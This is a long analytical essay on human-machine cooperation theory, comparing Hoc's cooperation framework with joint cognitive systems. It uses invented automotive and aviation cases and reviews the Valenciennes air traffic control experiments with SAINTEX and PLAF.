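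A machine can contribute to a common frame of reference if the data it acts on agree with what its partner believes. It does not need to picture anything the way a person does. If the crew expect the autopilot to level off at 3,000 feet but its target is 2,000, both may do their own jobs correctly and still fly the aircraft too low. Rauffet adds that the frame includes the team and the other agents as resources, as well as the situation. This fits Bainbridge's advice that people must know which tasks the computer is handling.

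A common frame can interfere with mutual control, because agents who share a picture of the situation also share its errors. Suppose a controller misses 5% of conflicts and a checking program misses 10%. If their misses are independent, only 0.5% of conflicts get past both. But if half of the controller's misses come from wrong altitudes on the radar, and the program uses the same altitudes, at least 2.5% get past both, five times as many. Partners need to agree on the plan, but they can check it better with separate sources of information.

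### Know-how-to-cooperate

Flemisch and colleagues distinguish between controlling a process and cooperating with others who control it. The distinction goes back to 1998, when Millot and Marie-Pierre Lemoine (later Pacaux-Lemoine) called the first ability know-how and the second know-how-to-cooperate. Millot and Vanderhaegen divide know-how-to-cooperate into managing interference and facilitating other agents' goals, and associate facilitation with generosity. A steering device that yields when the driver turns the wheel manages interference. If it also moved over a little within the lane so that the driver could see past a lorry, it would facilitate the driver's goal.

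Pacaux-Lemoine later divided know-how-to-cooperate into internal and external sides. Rauffet describes the internal side as the ability to build a model of the partner and infer its intentions, and the external side as the ability to observe and communicate with it. A machine can easily have one without the other. An autopilot that announces every mode change is communicating, but it may be unable to detect whether the pilot heard.

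Millot and Vanderhaegen add a "need-to-cooperate", which depends on whether an agent has enough know-how and remaining capacity for the task. It also includes motivation and trust. Machines can estimate know-how and remaining capacity. In one air traffic control experiment, a program assessed the difficulty of the work and decided when to take over some of it. Motivation has no obvious counterpart in such a program, so this part of the scheme fits people better than machines.

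The overlap between the partners' know-how determines which kinds of interference they can use. The Danish researcher Kjeld Schmidt had distinguished three forms of cooperation. In the augmentative form, agents with the same skills divide a task that is too large for one of them. In the debative form, they compare their results on the same task. In the integrative form, agents with different skills do different parts of a task. Redundancy and mutual control require enough overlap for one partner to replace the other or judge its work. This is an argument against applying Fitts's list literally. If a designer gives the machine only what people do badly, and people only what the machine does badly, neither partner can take over from the other or check its work.

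### The common work space

People build a common frame of reference largely through conversation. Pacaux-Lemoine and Serge Debernard were designing machines that could not converse, so they proposed a common work space, an interface through which human and machine exchange knowledge and intentions. According to Flemisch and colleagues, this interface can use vision, sound or touch, and it gives information about the process and about the other agents' current and future activities. An ordinary radar screen gives information only about the process.

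Guiost and colleagues describe one for air traffic control, built after an earlier support tool had hampered controllers by proposing strategies that conflicted with their own. A controller who sees a conflict between aircraft groups them on the screen in a coloured "cluster". The cluster shows how close the aircraft will come, the strategy for separating them and the instructions to send. Controllers keep a cluster in a separate column until they are certain of their diagnosis, and then publish it. The program, STAR, can complete the description of the problem. It calculates flight paths from the controller's strategy, and the controller decides whether to give the instructions personally or delegate them to STAR.

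The designers did not let STAR choose strategies, because they wanted to avoid conflicts over decisions. They gave it some know-how-to-cooperate, and this restriction also removed one source of interference. However, a program that always adopts the controller's strategy cannot flag a bad one.

Guiost and colleagues treat the work space as the visible form of the common frame of reference. That is slightly too strong, because a screen contains only what the agents have entered. If a controller changes plans without updating the cluster, the controller and STAR still share a work space but no longer share a frame of reference.

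### Whether a machine can "try"

The management condition includes the word "tries", which seems to imply an intention. In the debate that Doran and colleagues report, researchers disagreed about whether cooperation needs one. Norman argued that agents cooperate only if they intend to act together. In his example, a car comes up behind a lorry in the middle lane of a motorway, and the lorry moves out of the lane. The car's driver may think the lorry driver is being cooperative, but the lorry driver may not have seen the car and may just be approaching an exit. Doran did not require an intention. For him, it was enough that an agent's actions furthered both its own goals and another agent's, even if those goals were only implicit in its design.

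Neither position fits Hoc's wording well. Norman's would exclude nearly every machine Hoc was writing about, while Doran's includes help that comes about by luck, such as the lorry's. Castelfranchi and Conte (1992), in *Emergent Functionality Among Intelligent Systems*, describe an intermediate case. They imagine two vandals who independently enter a gallery to destroy the same painting. A guard intercepts one, which allows the other to reach the painting. The help is accidental. Now suppose that someone who owns other works by the painter sent both vandals and planned the distraction to raise the value of those works, without telling either vandal about the other. The vandals still do not intend to help each other, but the help is no longer accidental, because their actions follow a third person's plan. Castelfranchi and Conte call this "out-designed" cooperation.

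An engineer can fill the role of the third person. This suggests a weaker sense of trying, in which a machine tries to manage interference if it has a mechanism that responds to the interference and its designers included that mechanism because it helps the partner. The light curtain meets both conditions. The fixed guard does not meet the first, and neither does the lorry if its driver did not respond to the car.

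This weaker sense does not capture everything people mean by cooperation. Castelfranchi himself held in 1997 that important levels of cooperation require agents with beliefs, desires and intentions. Philosophers dispute whether the intentions have to be shared, and *Cooperation: With or Without Shared Intentions* argues that they do not. The weaker sense is most convincing for cooperation in action, where a sensor can often detect the interference directly, and is harder to apply to a partner's plans.

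### Five hard cases

The following cases all meet the interference condition, at least loosely, so the management condition does most of the sorting.

When somebody in a hot room opens a window to cool it, the thermostat may turn on the heating, so that each works against the other. The thermostat does nothing to manage this conflict, because it responds in the same way to an open window and a cold night. If an electrician adds a switch that cuts the heating while the window is open, the system responds to what the person is doing and stops opposing it. It then meets the test for the weaker sense of trying, although it has no intentions. This doesn't show that the definition is too generous, because the cooperation is of the simplest sort, at the level of action only. The switch cuts the heating whatever the person's reason for opening the window, even if it was to shake out a tablecloth.

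When a driver brakes so hard that a wheel is about to lock, anti-lock brakes release and reapply the pressure several times a second, so that the wheel keeps turning and the driver can still steer. The driver's braking interferes with the system's goal, and the system partly overrides it. The system measures the wheel, not the driver, but it detects the interference indirectly because the braking is what makes the wheel lock. Its designers also meant it to help the driver, so it narrowly meets Hoc's definition, again without having an intention of its own. The driver has to adjust too, by keeping the foot down when the pedal starts to pulse. Still, describing the driver and the brakes as two agents adds little here. In Hollnagel and Woods's terms, they stop the car together, and the brakes amplify the driver's control.

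Every move by a chess program affects its opponent's plans, and the program is very good at anticipating the replies. It uses this skill to make the opponent's task harder, so it does not cooperate under the 1997 wording. Under the 1996 wording, agents manage interference to facilitate "the individual activities". A chess program facilitates its own activity, so this wording excludes it only if the phrase covers both partners' activities. Whether the program has intentions makes no difference, because its moves hinder the opponent either way. Predicting a partner is therefore not sufficient for know-how-to-cooperate. A chess tutor can use the same predictions to point out a beginner's blunders, and it does cooperate.

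Doran counted two robots carrying a large object as cooperating if each has the goal of moving it and neither could do so alone. Hoc's definition is stricter because it also requires each agent to try to manage interference between them. If a robot helping a person carry a table steers around the furniture at a fixed speed while the person stumbles after it, the robot pursues the common goal but leaves the person to manage all the interference. If it measures the pull through the table and slows down when the person lags behind, it meets the management condition, which here requires a force sensor rather than an intention. Norman would still object that the robot has no commitment to carrying the table together. This could become visible if the person put down one end to open a door, because the sensor would detect the change in pull but would not make the robot wait.

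Suppose a program reports that, under a controller's plan, two aircraft will pass too close at 14:20. Millot and Vanderhaegen call this arrangement vertical, because the human makes all the decisions and the machine only advises. In a horizontal arrangement, both can act on the process. The program cannot move an aircraft, so it interferes only with the controller's planning, and the controller affects its work by changing the plan. Its warning is a form of mutual control, but a warning alone does not show that the program manages interference. If it prints only "plan rejected", the controller has to find the fault and deal with the interruption. It meets the management condition if it identifies the two aircraft and holds back minor warnings while the controller is talking to a pilot. Programmers can build both features without giving the program an intention. It would need more than these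 features to stop repeating a warning after the controller had explained why the plan was safe, because it would have to store the reason in a form that its later checks could use and bring the warning back if the reason no longer applied.

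## Does growing machine autonomy favour the cooperation view?

Hoc's definition covers devices as simple as anti-lock brakes, but he developed it for machines that do much more on their own. In *From human–machine interaction to human–machine cooperation*, Hoc (2000) argued that such machines make a theory of cooperation necessary. Interface research had aimed to make computers friendly, usable and transparent, which he thought was no longer enough once computers were also flying aircraft.

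### The argument in steps

1. Machines no longer only process information. They also act on dynamic situations, as people did before them.
2. No one fully controls these situations, and uncertain factors affect them, so nobody can plan for everything that may happen.
3. The human and the machine must therefore both keep some freedom to adapt to what nobody foresaw.
4. Two parties that each adapt to the same situation will sometimes interfere with each other.
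5. A theory of interfaces does not explain how to manage this interference, but a theory of cooperation does.
6. The study of such machines therefore needs a theory of cooperation.

Hoc states steps 1, 3 and 6 and the first half of step 2 in nearly these words. The rest is a reconstruction. Step 4 relies on the idea of interference from his definition. Step 5 is necessary because two parties could constantly interfere with each other and still need only better displays.

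### Two senses of autonomy

Machines acted on dynamic situations long before 2000. Governors regulated the speed of steam engines in the eighteenth century, and people could work beside them without a theory of cooperation. Step 1 therefore supports the conclusion only if newer machines differ in some way that matters, and this difference is usually called autonomy.

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, in *Coactive Design*, distinguish two senses of autonomy. Self-sufficiency is the ability to do a task without help, and self-directedness is freedom from outside control while doing it. Suppose a car can park itself perfectly but moves only while the driver holds down a button. It is self-sufficient at parking but has little self-direction, so it will seldom surprise the driver by starting to move. An automatic emergency brake has more self-direction because it determines when to brake, although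 braking is all it can do.

Hoc's argument depends mainly on self-directedness, because a machine that acts only on request has little of the freedom that step 3 requires. Making such a machine far more capable would not strengthen his case much.

Autonomy also depends on the task, and almost any machine is fully autonomous at a small enough one. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) cites the Urban Challenge, a contest for driverless cars run by the American defence research agency DARPA. The entrants were built to complete a course without help, but a car that did so might have been far from autonomous at going out for groceries. Some of the unsuccessful cars could follow a road but not deal with traffic, so they would have counted as fully autonomous on an empty road.

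Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels have the same limitation. The original title of their table restricted it to "a single elemental decisive step", but later researchers applied it to whole jobs. A claim about growing autonomy therefore has to specify the task. For example, a car will often come into conflict with its driver when it starts to change lanes by itself, but seldom because it gets better at staying in its lane.

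### How freely can a machine adapt?

The second step is common ground. *The Human in Control*, a paper on modelling joint cognitive systems, holds that most systems of people and technology are underspecified, meaning nobody can fully describe in advance what they should do. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) make a similar point in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*. They distinguish work as designers and managers imagine it from work as people do it, and think a gap between the two will always remain.

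One of their examples comes from Cook and Woods, who studied anaesthetic teams with new equipment for monitoring patients during heart surgery. The teams needed to see rapid changes in blood pressure, which the equipment did not readily show. So before each operation, technicians plugged in the cables, labelled the channels, zeroed the sensors and assigned the readings to a particular window. The staff came to call the result the "normal" screen, although they had to rebuild it every time. This is good evidence for the human half of step 3, since the equipment was useful only because people adapted it.

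The machine half is less secure. Hollnagel and Dekker describe a machine as a finite automaton, which consists of a set of inputs *I*, a set of outputs *O*, a set of internal states *S* and two rules:

- λ: *S* × *I* → *S* gives the next state for each combination of state and input.
- δ: *S* × *I* → *O* gives the output for each such combination.

A car's cruise control might be in the state "following" and receive the input "gap too short". The first rule keeps it in the same state, and the second gives the output "brake". If the driver does something for which there is no rule, the machine may ignore it or go to a default state. It may also mistake the action for another input and malfunction. A driver who looks over one shoulder before changing lanes tells a human passenger what is about to happen, but the look is not an input to the cruise control. The driver has to express the intention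 through an input the machine accepts, such as pressing the accelerator. On this account, the person does nearly all the adapting, and Hollnagel and Dekker conclude that such designs force the user to behave like an automaton too.

This underestimates the machine. Its designer does not need to foresee every event, because a single rule for short gaps covers any car that enters the lane. The machine's states can also store experience. A cruise control could record the distance a driver usually keeps and use that as its target. This would be a limited kind of adaptation, and the formal description would still hold.

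Machine learning extends the range of machine autonomy, because engineers no longer write each rule. Xu (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)*, lists the ability to adapt to unpredictable environments among the features that separate AI systems from earlier machines, but concedes that current technology does not yet fully have all of these features. Earlier machines could also act without being told to, as the controller that masked the leak in a tank did when it opened the valve. Xu therefore overstates the difference when he writes that earlier machines passively received instructions and that only humans could initiate actions.

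Step 3 is therefore true of both parties, but to different degrees. The machine adapts within a range set by its design or training, and the person has to deal with whatever falls outside it.

### What the argument leaves out

Adaptation can lead to conflict even when neither party makes a mistake. Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais studied such conflicts by treating the human operator and the autopilot as agents and modelling two real cases with Petri nets. A Petri net is a diagram in which tokens move between places, and each move requires certain places to hold a token. The net is in deadlock when no further move is possible, and in their models a deadlock can reveal a conflict between operator and machine.

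In an invented example, an autopilot will start to descend only after the pilot confirms the new altitude. The pilot thinks entering the altitude was enough and will look at the display again only once the descent begins. The move "start descent" needs a token in "altitude confirmed", and the move "confirm" needs one in "pilot looking at the display". Neither place has a token, so the pilot and the autopilot both wait. An analyst who checked their procedures separately would find nothing wrong with either.

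This supports step 4, though designers can reduce interference by reducing a machine's freedom. The designers of the air traffic control program STAR did this by not letting it choose strategies. Two machines or people with unrelated tasks may also adapt continually without affecting each other.

The larger problem is that the example can support either view. To find the deadlock, an analyst has to model the pilot and the autopilot separately, as Hoc would. But the deadlock exists only in the combined net, so Hollnagel and Woods could use the same example to argue that one has to study the whole. Hollnagel and Dekker start from almost the same fact as step 4. They criticise the assumption that replacing one part of a system has only the intended effects, which generally holds only if the parts do not interact or wear out. They then argue for describing the machine's functioning together with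 the person's.

Hoc's argument compares a theory of cooperation with a theory of interfaces, but the theory of joint cognitive systems is a third option. Hollnagel and Woods also thought that studying the interface was inadequate, which is why they preferred co-agency to interaction. Even if all of Hoc's premises are true, they show only that machines which act on their own need more than interface design, and the theory of joint cognitive systems might supply what is missing.

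Hoc's argument favours his own framework only if explaining how the whole performs requires describing what each party is trying to do. The earlier examples of the leaking tank and the two alarms support this premise, since in both cases a joint measure revealed the failure and a description of the two parties explained it. But this leads to a more modest conclusion than Hoc's, that the cooperation view is a necessary part of a joint analysis rather than a replacement for it.

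### Interdependence instead of autonomy

Johnson and colleagues challenge the focus on autonomy. They argue that researchers have mostly asked how much a machine can do alone or how much freedom to give it. In their approach, coactive design, a designer should first work out how the human and the machine will depend on each other, and then build the machine's abilities to suit that interdependence.

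A robot vacuum cleaner in an empty flat can clean the floor without help, and there is nobody for it to interfere with. If its owner comes home and starts to mop the kitchen, the two have to stay out of each other's way, and the owner wants the robot to avoid the wet floor. The robot is as autonomous as before, but the two now need to cooperate because they depend on each other.

Johnson and colleagues distinguish several kinds of dependence:

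- A hard dependency is one without which an activity cannot go ahead. A robot that has to enter a room with one door depends on that door.
- A soft dependency is optional but can change what a party does. A colleague who says "I'm running late" has not made the work possible, but others may now start without them.
- A monitoring dependency arises when one party has to know how another is getting on, either by watching or by waiting for a signal. Somebody who needs a lift can watch the doors or listen for the bell.

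They argue that designers have given soft dependencies too little attention, and in the later article they report their impression that these dependencies distinguish great teams from good ones. Hoc's framework can already include soft dependencies, because his requirement that agents try to make each other's activities easier covers a great deal of optional help, even between parties with no common task.

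The evidence for coactive design is thin. Johnson and colleagues ran a pilot study in which players searched nine virtual rooms for coloured blocks and delivered them in a required order. Each player could see only the room they were in, but the players could talk freely. As the required order became more complex, they made more attempts to coordinate. Typically, about 60% of their communication was updates on progress and block locations, although a team could finish the task without these updates. All twelve participants were human. The teams had two, three, four, five, six and eight members, 28 places in all, so some people must have played in more than one team. Johnson and colleagues say that no firm conclusions follow. The study shows that people choose to exchange such updates, but not that a machine providing them would improve a team.

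Johnson and colleagues' criticism of levels of automation does not depend on the pilot. They took a middle level of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, at which the computer finds options, selects one and acts, and listed what each party needs from the other at every stage. The human needs the options, the computer's reasons and its degree of confidence, while the computer needs the human's preferences, constraints and approval. They then considered letting the computer go straight from finding options to selecting one, without waiting for a request. This looks like a higher level on the scale, but the list shows that the human no longer sees the options and can no longer influence the selection by choosing when to ask for it. The exercise also exposed a gap in the original description, which has the computer inform the human "in plenty of time to stop it" but includes no function for stopping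 it.

They still think autonomy is relevant. They call some independence a prerequisite for interdependence, since a machine that can do nothing alone is a burden to a team. They also cite Stubbs's work on a remote rover, in which transparency became the biggest problem as autonomy increased. Hoc's argument would predict this.

They also argue for teamwork on the grounds that more autonomy cannot overcome failed autonomy, because every machine is imperfect. This argument is weak because designers regularly do this when they give an aircraft a second flight computer in case the first one fails. The argument works better for failures that every computer on board would share, such as a situation for which none of them has a rule.

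Suppose a job consists of ten decisions, each of which affects all the others. If the machine makes *m* of them and the person makes the rest, there are *m*(10 − *m*) pairs with one decision made by each. In this example, *m* represents the machine's autonomy, and the number of pairs represents the interdependence between machine and person.

| Decisions the machine makes | Pairs shared between human and machine |
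|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 21 |
| 5 | 25 |
| 7 | 21 |
| 9 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 |

Going from one automated decision to five nearly triples the opportunities for interference, but going from five to nine removes most of them. If this is roughly right, growing autonomy favours the cooperation view up to a point and then makes it less relevant. For example, a driverless train on a closed track is highly autonomous but has little need to cooperate with anyone on board.

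The calculation wrongly treats all decisions as equally important. Bainbridge's operators are left with the decisions that nobody knew how to automate, so the nine pairs that remain near the end may be harder to manage than the 25 in the middle. If a person has to take over when the machine fails, the two also still depend on each other at *m* = 10, even though the machine makes every decision on a normal day. The cooperation view therefore loses its relevance only when the person is no longer needed, even as a backup.

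### A cruise control that brakes

Cars are somewhere in the middle of this range. Adaptive cruise control holds the speed the driver sets and slows the car to keep a set distance from the vehicle ahead. In *Cooperation between drivers and automation*, Hoc, Young and Blosseville suggest that poor communication between driver and machine causes many of the psychological problems that automation brings. The following case and its numbers are invented to compare the two views.

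A driver is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) with the cruise control set to keep 50 metres from the car ahead. The driver is about to move into the faster lane to overtake. A car in that lane is 60 metres behind and travelling at 33 metres per second, which leaves enough room. Then another car, travelling at 28 metres per second, cuts in 30 metres ahead. The cruise control brakes at 2 metres per second squared for two seconds, slowing the driver's car to 26 metres per second.

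If the driver had kept going at 30, the car behind would have been 54 metres away after those two seconds and closing at 3 metres per second, leaving 18 seconds before it drew level. Because of the braking, the car behind is 50 metres away and closing at 7 metres per second, so the driver has about 7 seconds. The cruise control has opened the gap ahead, as its designers intended, but it has also removed more than half of the time available for the manoeuvre.

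An analyst who treats driver and car as a joint cognitive system would begin with that loss of time. In Hollnagel's model of driving, the disturbance spreads from tracking to the slower loop in which the driver planned to overtake. A driver who had been in tactical control may now pull out in a hurry. The analyst would measure distances to the surrounding cars and how often drivers completed the manoeuvre or abandoned it safely. Whether the driver or the device had braked would not matter much. A likely remedy would be gentler braking when the car in front is only slightly slower, as here.

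The cooperation view treats the case as an interaction between the device's goal of keeping 50 metres of clear road and the driver's goal of changing lanes, in which neither can predict the other's next action well enough. An analyst would measure whether drivers could predict the braking, whether the device could detect that they were about to overtake, and which one resolved the conflict. *Design and Evaluation of an Advanced Driver Assistance System* applies this approach to two simulated cruise controls that adapted to the driver's style, one of which was presumed to have both better know-how and better know-how-to-cooperate. In the invented case, a likely remedy would be for the device to treat the indicator as a sign of the driver's intention and accept a shorter gap for a few seconds.

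| | Joint cognitive system | Human-machine cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| What went wrong | Driver and car lost the time they needed to overtake | The device's goal conflicted with a goal of the driver's that it could not detect |
| What to measure | Distances, time available, manoeuvres completed or safely abandoned | Predictions of the partner's actions, overrides, who resolves conflicts |
| What to change | How hard the car brakes | What driver and device tell each other |

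Much of this difference is in wording. "A disturbance that spreads between loops" and "interference between goals" describe the same two seconds of braking. Either analyst could think of using the indicator, and both would want to know what happens when a driver indicates and then decides not to overtake.

A joint-systems analyst and a cooperation analyst would disagree about a driver who has learned to switch the cruise control off before every overtaking manoeuvre. Measures of joint performance would be excellent, since the car never brakes at the wrong moment. The cooperation analyst would object that the driver is managing all the interference and the device none of it. The disagreement matters because it leads to different decisions about whether the device needs any work. The cooperation analyst seems to be right, because the good record depends on the driver remembering every time,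 and a test on alert drivers may not include a time when one forgets.

The joint view does better when the effects reach beyond the human and machine, as when a braking car starts a traffic jam behind it. Someone who measured only the cooperation in each car would miss the jam, whereas Hollnagel and Woods would widen the system's boundary to include the traffic. Hoc's framework could include the other drivers as agents, but it gives less guidance on when to do so.

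The two views can also lead to opposite designs. A cooperative device might warn the driver and wait one second for a reaction before braking. If the car in front is 30 metres ahead and travelling 2 metres per second slower, the wait uses up 2 metres of the gap, which is acceptable to avoid surprising the driver. If the car in front is 12 metres per second slower, the wait uses up 12 metres, and a designer should choose to brake immediately, whichever view they started from. So neither criterion can be right for every case, and the closing speed determines which one should take priority.

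### How far the two camps overlap

Woods's First Law of Cooperative Systems is that it is not cooperation if one party does everything. This fits the calculation above, in which the shared pairs disappear when either the human or the machine makes all ten decisions. The rule is closer to a definition than a law, since no observation could refute it, and it cannot show that any particular machine cooperates. But it counts the parties separately, as Hoc's definition does.

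*Joint Cognitive Systems, Cooperative Systems and Decision Support Systems* reviews the three types of system in its title and finds that all have trouble with cooperation between user and system. It recommends that such a system behave more like an intelligent assistant than like an expert. Woods made much the same point in 1985 when he compared a good machine adviser to a member of staff.

The units of study can also fit inside one another. *The machine as a partner*, on the design of human-machine teams, describes societies of agents whose members can themselves consist of human or machine agents. Researchers could then treat a car and its driver as two cooperating agents to explain why the car braked, and as a single agent among hundreds to explain why the motorway is blocked.

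Flemisch and colleagues combine several of these approaches in one framework. It has an operational layer for immediate control, a tactical layer for manoeuvres and a strategic layer for the route. A fourth, "cooperational" layer runs across these three and covers communication about the cooperation, such as who is doing what. On each layer, the human and the machine may share control by acting at the same time, or trade it by taking turns. The invented cruise control conflict crosses the operational and tactical layers, because the machine was controlling the speed while the driver was planning a manoeuvre that depended on that speed.

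One example, the H-Mode, takes its terms from horse riding. With a "tight rein" the driver has about 80% of the control and the machine 20%, with a "loose rein" the proportions are reversed, and with a "secured rein" the machine has all of it. The driver and the machine share control within the first two modes and trade it when the mode changes. This describes a designer's choices better than a single scale of autonomy does, though it leaves open which combination to choose.

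Flemisch and colleagues cite a model by Altendorf and colleagues that comes closest to merging the two views. It treats driver and machine as a single system with a joint utility, a common score for how good an outcome is, although each brings its own norms and values. In the cruise control case, the designer would have to weigh metres of clear road ahead against seconds available for overtaking to define this score. The two goals would still conflict, but the designer would have settled the conflict in advance by choosing the weights.

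Xu describes AI as a potential collaborator with which people can share tasks, trust and awareness of the situation in both directions. He places teams of humans and several AI agents under a "human-AI joint cognitive ecosystem paradigm". This differs considerably from Hollnagel and Woods's 2005 account, in which even a paper chart could be part of a joint cognitive system. Xu also insists that humans keep the leading role and the final decision, partly in response to Ben Shneiderman's concern that the idea of teaming with AI could lead to a loss of human control. Hoc's definition allows this because it doesn't require equal authority. Xu's view of AI as a collaborator is therefore compatible with Hoc's framework, even though he takes the term "joint cognitive" from Hollnagel and Woods.

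Hollnagel's recent position is harder to place. In 2024, he and Dekker still maintained that one has to describe a machine's functioning together with its user's. They added that any analogy one uses for the human will probably have to apply to the machine too. Since they wanted to keep some distinctly human elements in their description of the user, they had to apply the same elements to the machine, which they call "a kind of forced anthropomorphism". They give this as the reason for the idea of joint cognitive systems, and they quote the 1983 definition, which includes goals, knowledge and planning, instead of the broader one from 2005. They do not cite Hoc, but a machine that has goals and plans its actions is much closer to his cooperating agent than a paper chart is.

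The claim that both parties need the same kind of description is doubtful. A traffic engineer can model the lights at a junction as automata and the drivers as people who get impatient, and still predict how long the queue will be. Hoc does not need the claim, since a machine can meet both of his conditions with only sensors and rules.

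## Experiments on sharing work with a machine

STAR, the air traffic program that calculates flight paths from a controller's strategy, came out of a long series of experiments at the University of Valenciennes in northern France. From about 1990, engineers there had professional controllers and a machine share the work of resolving conflicts between aircraft, and Hoc later joined them to study how the controllers cooperated. The experiments mostly compare ways of dividing the work, so they provide only indirect evidence about whether the machine is an agent.

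### One controller and one machine

The first simulator, SPECTRA V1, had a single controller and a program called SAINTEX. According to *Cooperation between Humans and Machines* (Lemoine, Debernard and colleagues, 1996), SAINTEX could handle a conflict from beginning to end, but only if it involved two aircraft flying level on straight routes. SAINTEX turned one aircraft and later sent it back to its course. The controller had to handle everything else.

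The experimenters compared two ways of deciding which simple conflicts SAINTEX would take. Under manual allocation, the controller chose. Under automatic allocation, a program estimated the demands on the controller and, when they passed a set limit, gave SAINTEX the simple conflict with the nearest deadline. The controller could not take that conflict back.

Nine qualified controllers each managed an imaginary sector with 40 to 50 aircraft an hour and about 20 conflicts. Eight of them rated the work as most demanding when they had no help. Of those eight, four found automatic allocation the least demanding and four found manual allocation the least demanding. Automatic allocation seemed the safest, as it had the lowest ratio of near misses to conflicts.

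*Coopération Hommes-Machines dans les procédés complexes* (Lemoine Pacaux, 1998), a doctoral thesis that Hoc co-supervised, also reports results for six trainees who took part in the experiment. The qualified controllers left fewer conflicts unresolved with automatic allocation and recognised that it was more efficient, but they preferred manual allocation because they wanted to be able to control SAINTEX, particularly since they were legally responsible for any error. The trainees did better with manual allocation, which let them give SAINTEX more conflicts, but they preferred automatic allocation because it spared them the decision.

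The performance results have a serious weakness because everyone worked first without help, then with manual allocation and finally with automatic allocation. Practice with the simulator could therefore explain some or all of the improvement. Using a different traffic scenario each time prevented controllers from memorising the traffic, but they could still get better at using the screens. Lemoine Pacaux acknowledges this problem. The fixed order also affects the finding that safety was better in sessions where SAINTEX handled more of the conflicts, because the sessions in which it handled none always came first.

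The preferences are harder to explain by practice, and they reveal a problem that measuring joint performance would not. A controller who has to answer for an aircraft but can't take it back has responsibility without authority, the double bind that Woods described in 1985.

### Two controllers and two machines

Under manual allocation, one person had both to resolve conflicts and to plan who would resolve them. The next simulator, SPECTRA V2, added a planning controller to work with the radar controller (the executive controller of the earlier examples). It also had a second program, PLAF, which predicted when the radar controller would be overloaded.

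Three pairs of professional controllers worked under three conditions:

- In the unaided condition, they had no machine to take over conflicts.
- In manual allocation, either controller could give a simple conflict to SAINTEX.
- In proposed allocation, PLAF assigned the simple conflicts, and only the planning controller could change its decisions.

Each session lasted about an hour and a half and included about 60 aircraft, with six conflicts that SAINTEX could take and 30 that it could not. Lemoine Pacaux counted how often two aircraft came closer than the rules allow.

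| Separation errors | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 3 | 5 | 5 | 13 |
| Manual allocation | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Proposed allocation | 1 | 0 | 4 | 5 |

This time the experimenters balanced the order, so that each condition came first for one pair, second for another and third for the other. In total, the pairs made 9 errors in their first sessions, 7 in their second and 10 in their third, which shows no sign of improvement with practice. All three pairs made the most errors without help. If help had made no difference, the chance of this would be about 1 in 27, or 4%, so the result is fairly good evidence that the machines helped.

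The evidence that proposed allocation was better than manual allocation is much weaker. The two differed by three errors, and the third pair made four errors under each.

The traffic was also far heavier than any real controller would face. The thesis reports about 500 such errors a year in France for two million flights, or one in 4,000. The nine sessions had 26 errors in about 540 flights, or one in 21. The experiment tested how a machine helps overloaded people, and the machine might help much less on an ordinary day. Lemoine and colleagues report that some controllers considered SAINTEX useless for the traffic of the time, because handing over conflicts would have left them with too little work.

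Fuel use and transit times did not differ clearly between conditions, and the controllers' workload ratings followed no pattern. Lemoine Pacaux suggests that when SAINTEX took over a task, controllers used the time for others they would otherwise have neglected. If so, workload ratings are a poor measure of whether the machine helped.

### What the controllers talked about

To find out how the machines changed the work, Lemoine Pacaux recorded the controllers' conversations and divided each session into about 600 units. She classified the units with a scheme based partly on Hoc's framework, in which controllers can facilitate each other's tasks or manage interference between them. She found some substantial differences.

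| | Unaided | Manual allocation | Proposed allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions prompted by something conspicuous | 21% | 14% | 15% |
| Actions spent sorting the on-screen flight records | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Goal-related cooperation between controllers that made the other's task easier | 69% | 83% | 85% |
| Goal-related cooperation between controllers that managed interference | 20% | 15% | 15% |

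Sorting the records is part of planning, so she concluded that controllers with help planned more and reacted less. Debernard, Guiost and colleagues (2009) draw the same conclusion in *Integrating human factors in the design of intelligent systems*, citing Hoc and Lemoine's *Cognitive Evaluation of Human-Human and Human-Machine Cooperation Modes in Air Traffic Control* (1998) among others. This is plausible, but the figures are shares of what people said and did, and busier controllers may simply talk less about their plans.

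More surprisingly, the controllers cooperated with the machine differently under the two allocation methods. With manual allocation, making tasks easier accounted for 45% of the radar controllers' goal-related cooperation with the machines and 80% of the planning controllers'. With proposed allocation, where only the planning controller could overrule PLAF, the figures were 62% and 63%. The share devoted to managing interference fell for the radar controllers and rose for the planning controllers. Lemoine Pacaux interprets this as an effect of who makes the decision. In this interpretation, a controller who has to decide whether SAINTEX should take a conflict thinks about how its solution will affect the surrounding traffic, while one who does not decide treats SAINTEX mainly as a way to reduce workload.

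This change is better evidence than the error counts that Hoc's categories are useful, because a researcher who recorded only errors would have missed it. But it does not show that SAINTEX was cooperating. The controllers did the talking, and they would have had to think about interference from any device that turned aircraft, even one that met neither of Hoc's conditions.

### Signs of complacency

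A radar controller who thinks less about what SAINTEX is doing may miss mistakes. In their questionnaires, the radar controllers admitted they had not read SAINTEX's proposals, because their training had given them a rough idea of what it would do. This looks like complacency, defined here as an operator's failure to check work given to a machine.

However, Lemoine and colleagues write that the radar controllers in SPECTRA V2 continued to verify SAINTEX's actions. Both accounts could be true if the controllers ignored the proposals but watched the aircraft afterwards. That would be less safe than reading the proposals, because a controller watching the radar can't see a bad turn until the aircraft has started to turn. The radar controllers also trusted the planning controllers' judgment completely. Some of their apparent trust in SAINTEX may therefore have been trust in a colleague who had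 already looked at the proposal.

The questionnaires cannot show whether this was dangerous. To find out, an experimenter would need to make SAINTEX occasionally propose a bad turn and count how often each controller noticed. If SAINTEX almost never made a mistake, skipping its proposals could have been a sensible use of time in a sector with far too many aircraft.

Some evidence suggests that taking part in allocation kept the radar controllers better informed. With manual allocation, 55.6% of their instructions were changes of direction, compared with about 45% in the other two conditions. Lemoine Pacaux suggests that they could use more of these because they knew where and how SAINTEX would act. In her view, a change of direction, unlike a change of level, does not make the diverted aircraft interfere with those that SAINTEX controls. Manual allocation may therefore have made the controllers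 more attentive, but they also issued more instructions in total to resolve conflicts, which meant extra work for them and for pilots.

The simulator made checking harder in another way. In a real centre, the planning controller overhears the radar controller speaking to pilots and can catch a wrong instruction. In SPECTRA V2, controllers sent instructions through the screen, so the planning controller had to look for them or ask. The designers had unintentionally removed a form of mutual control between the two controllers that would not appear on a list of tasks to allocate.

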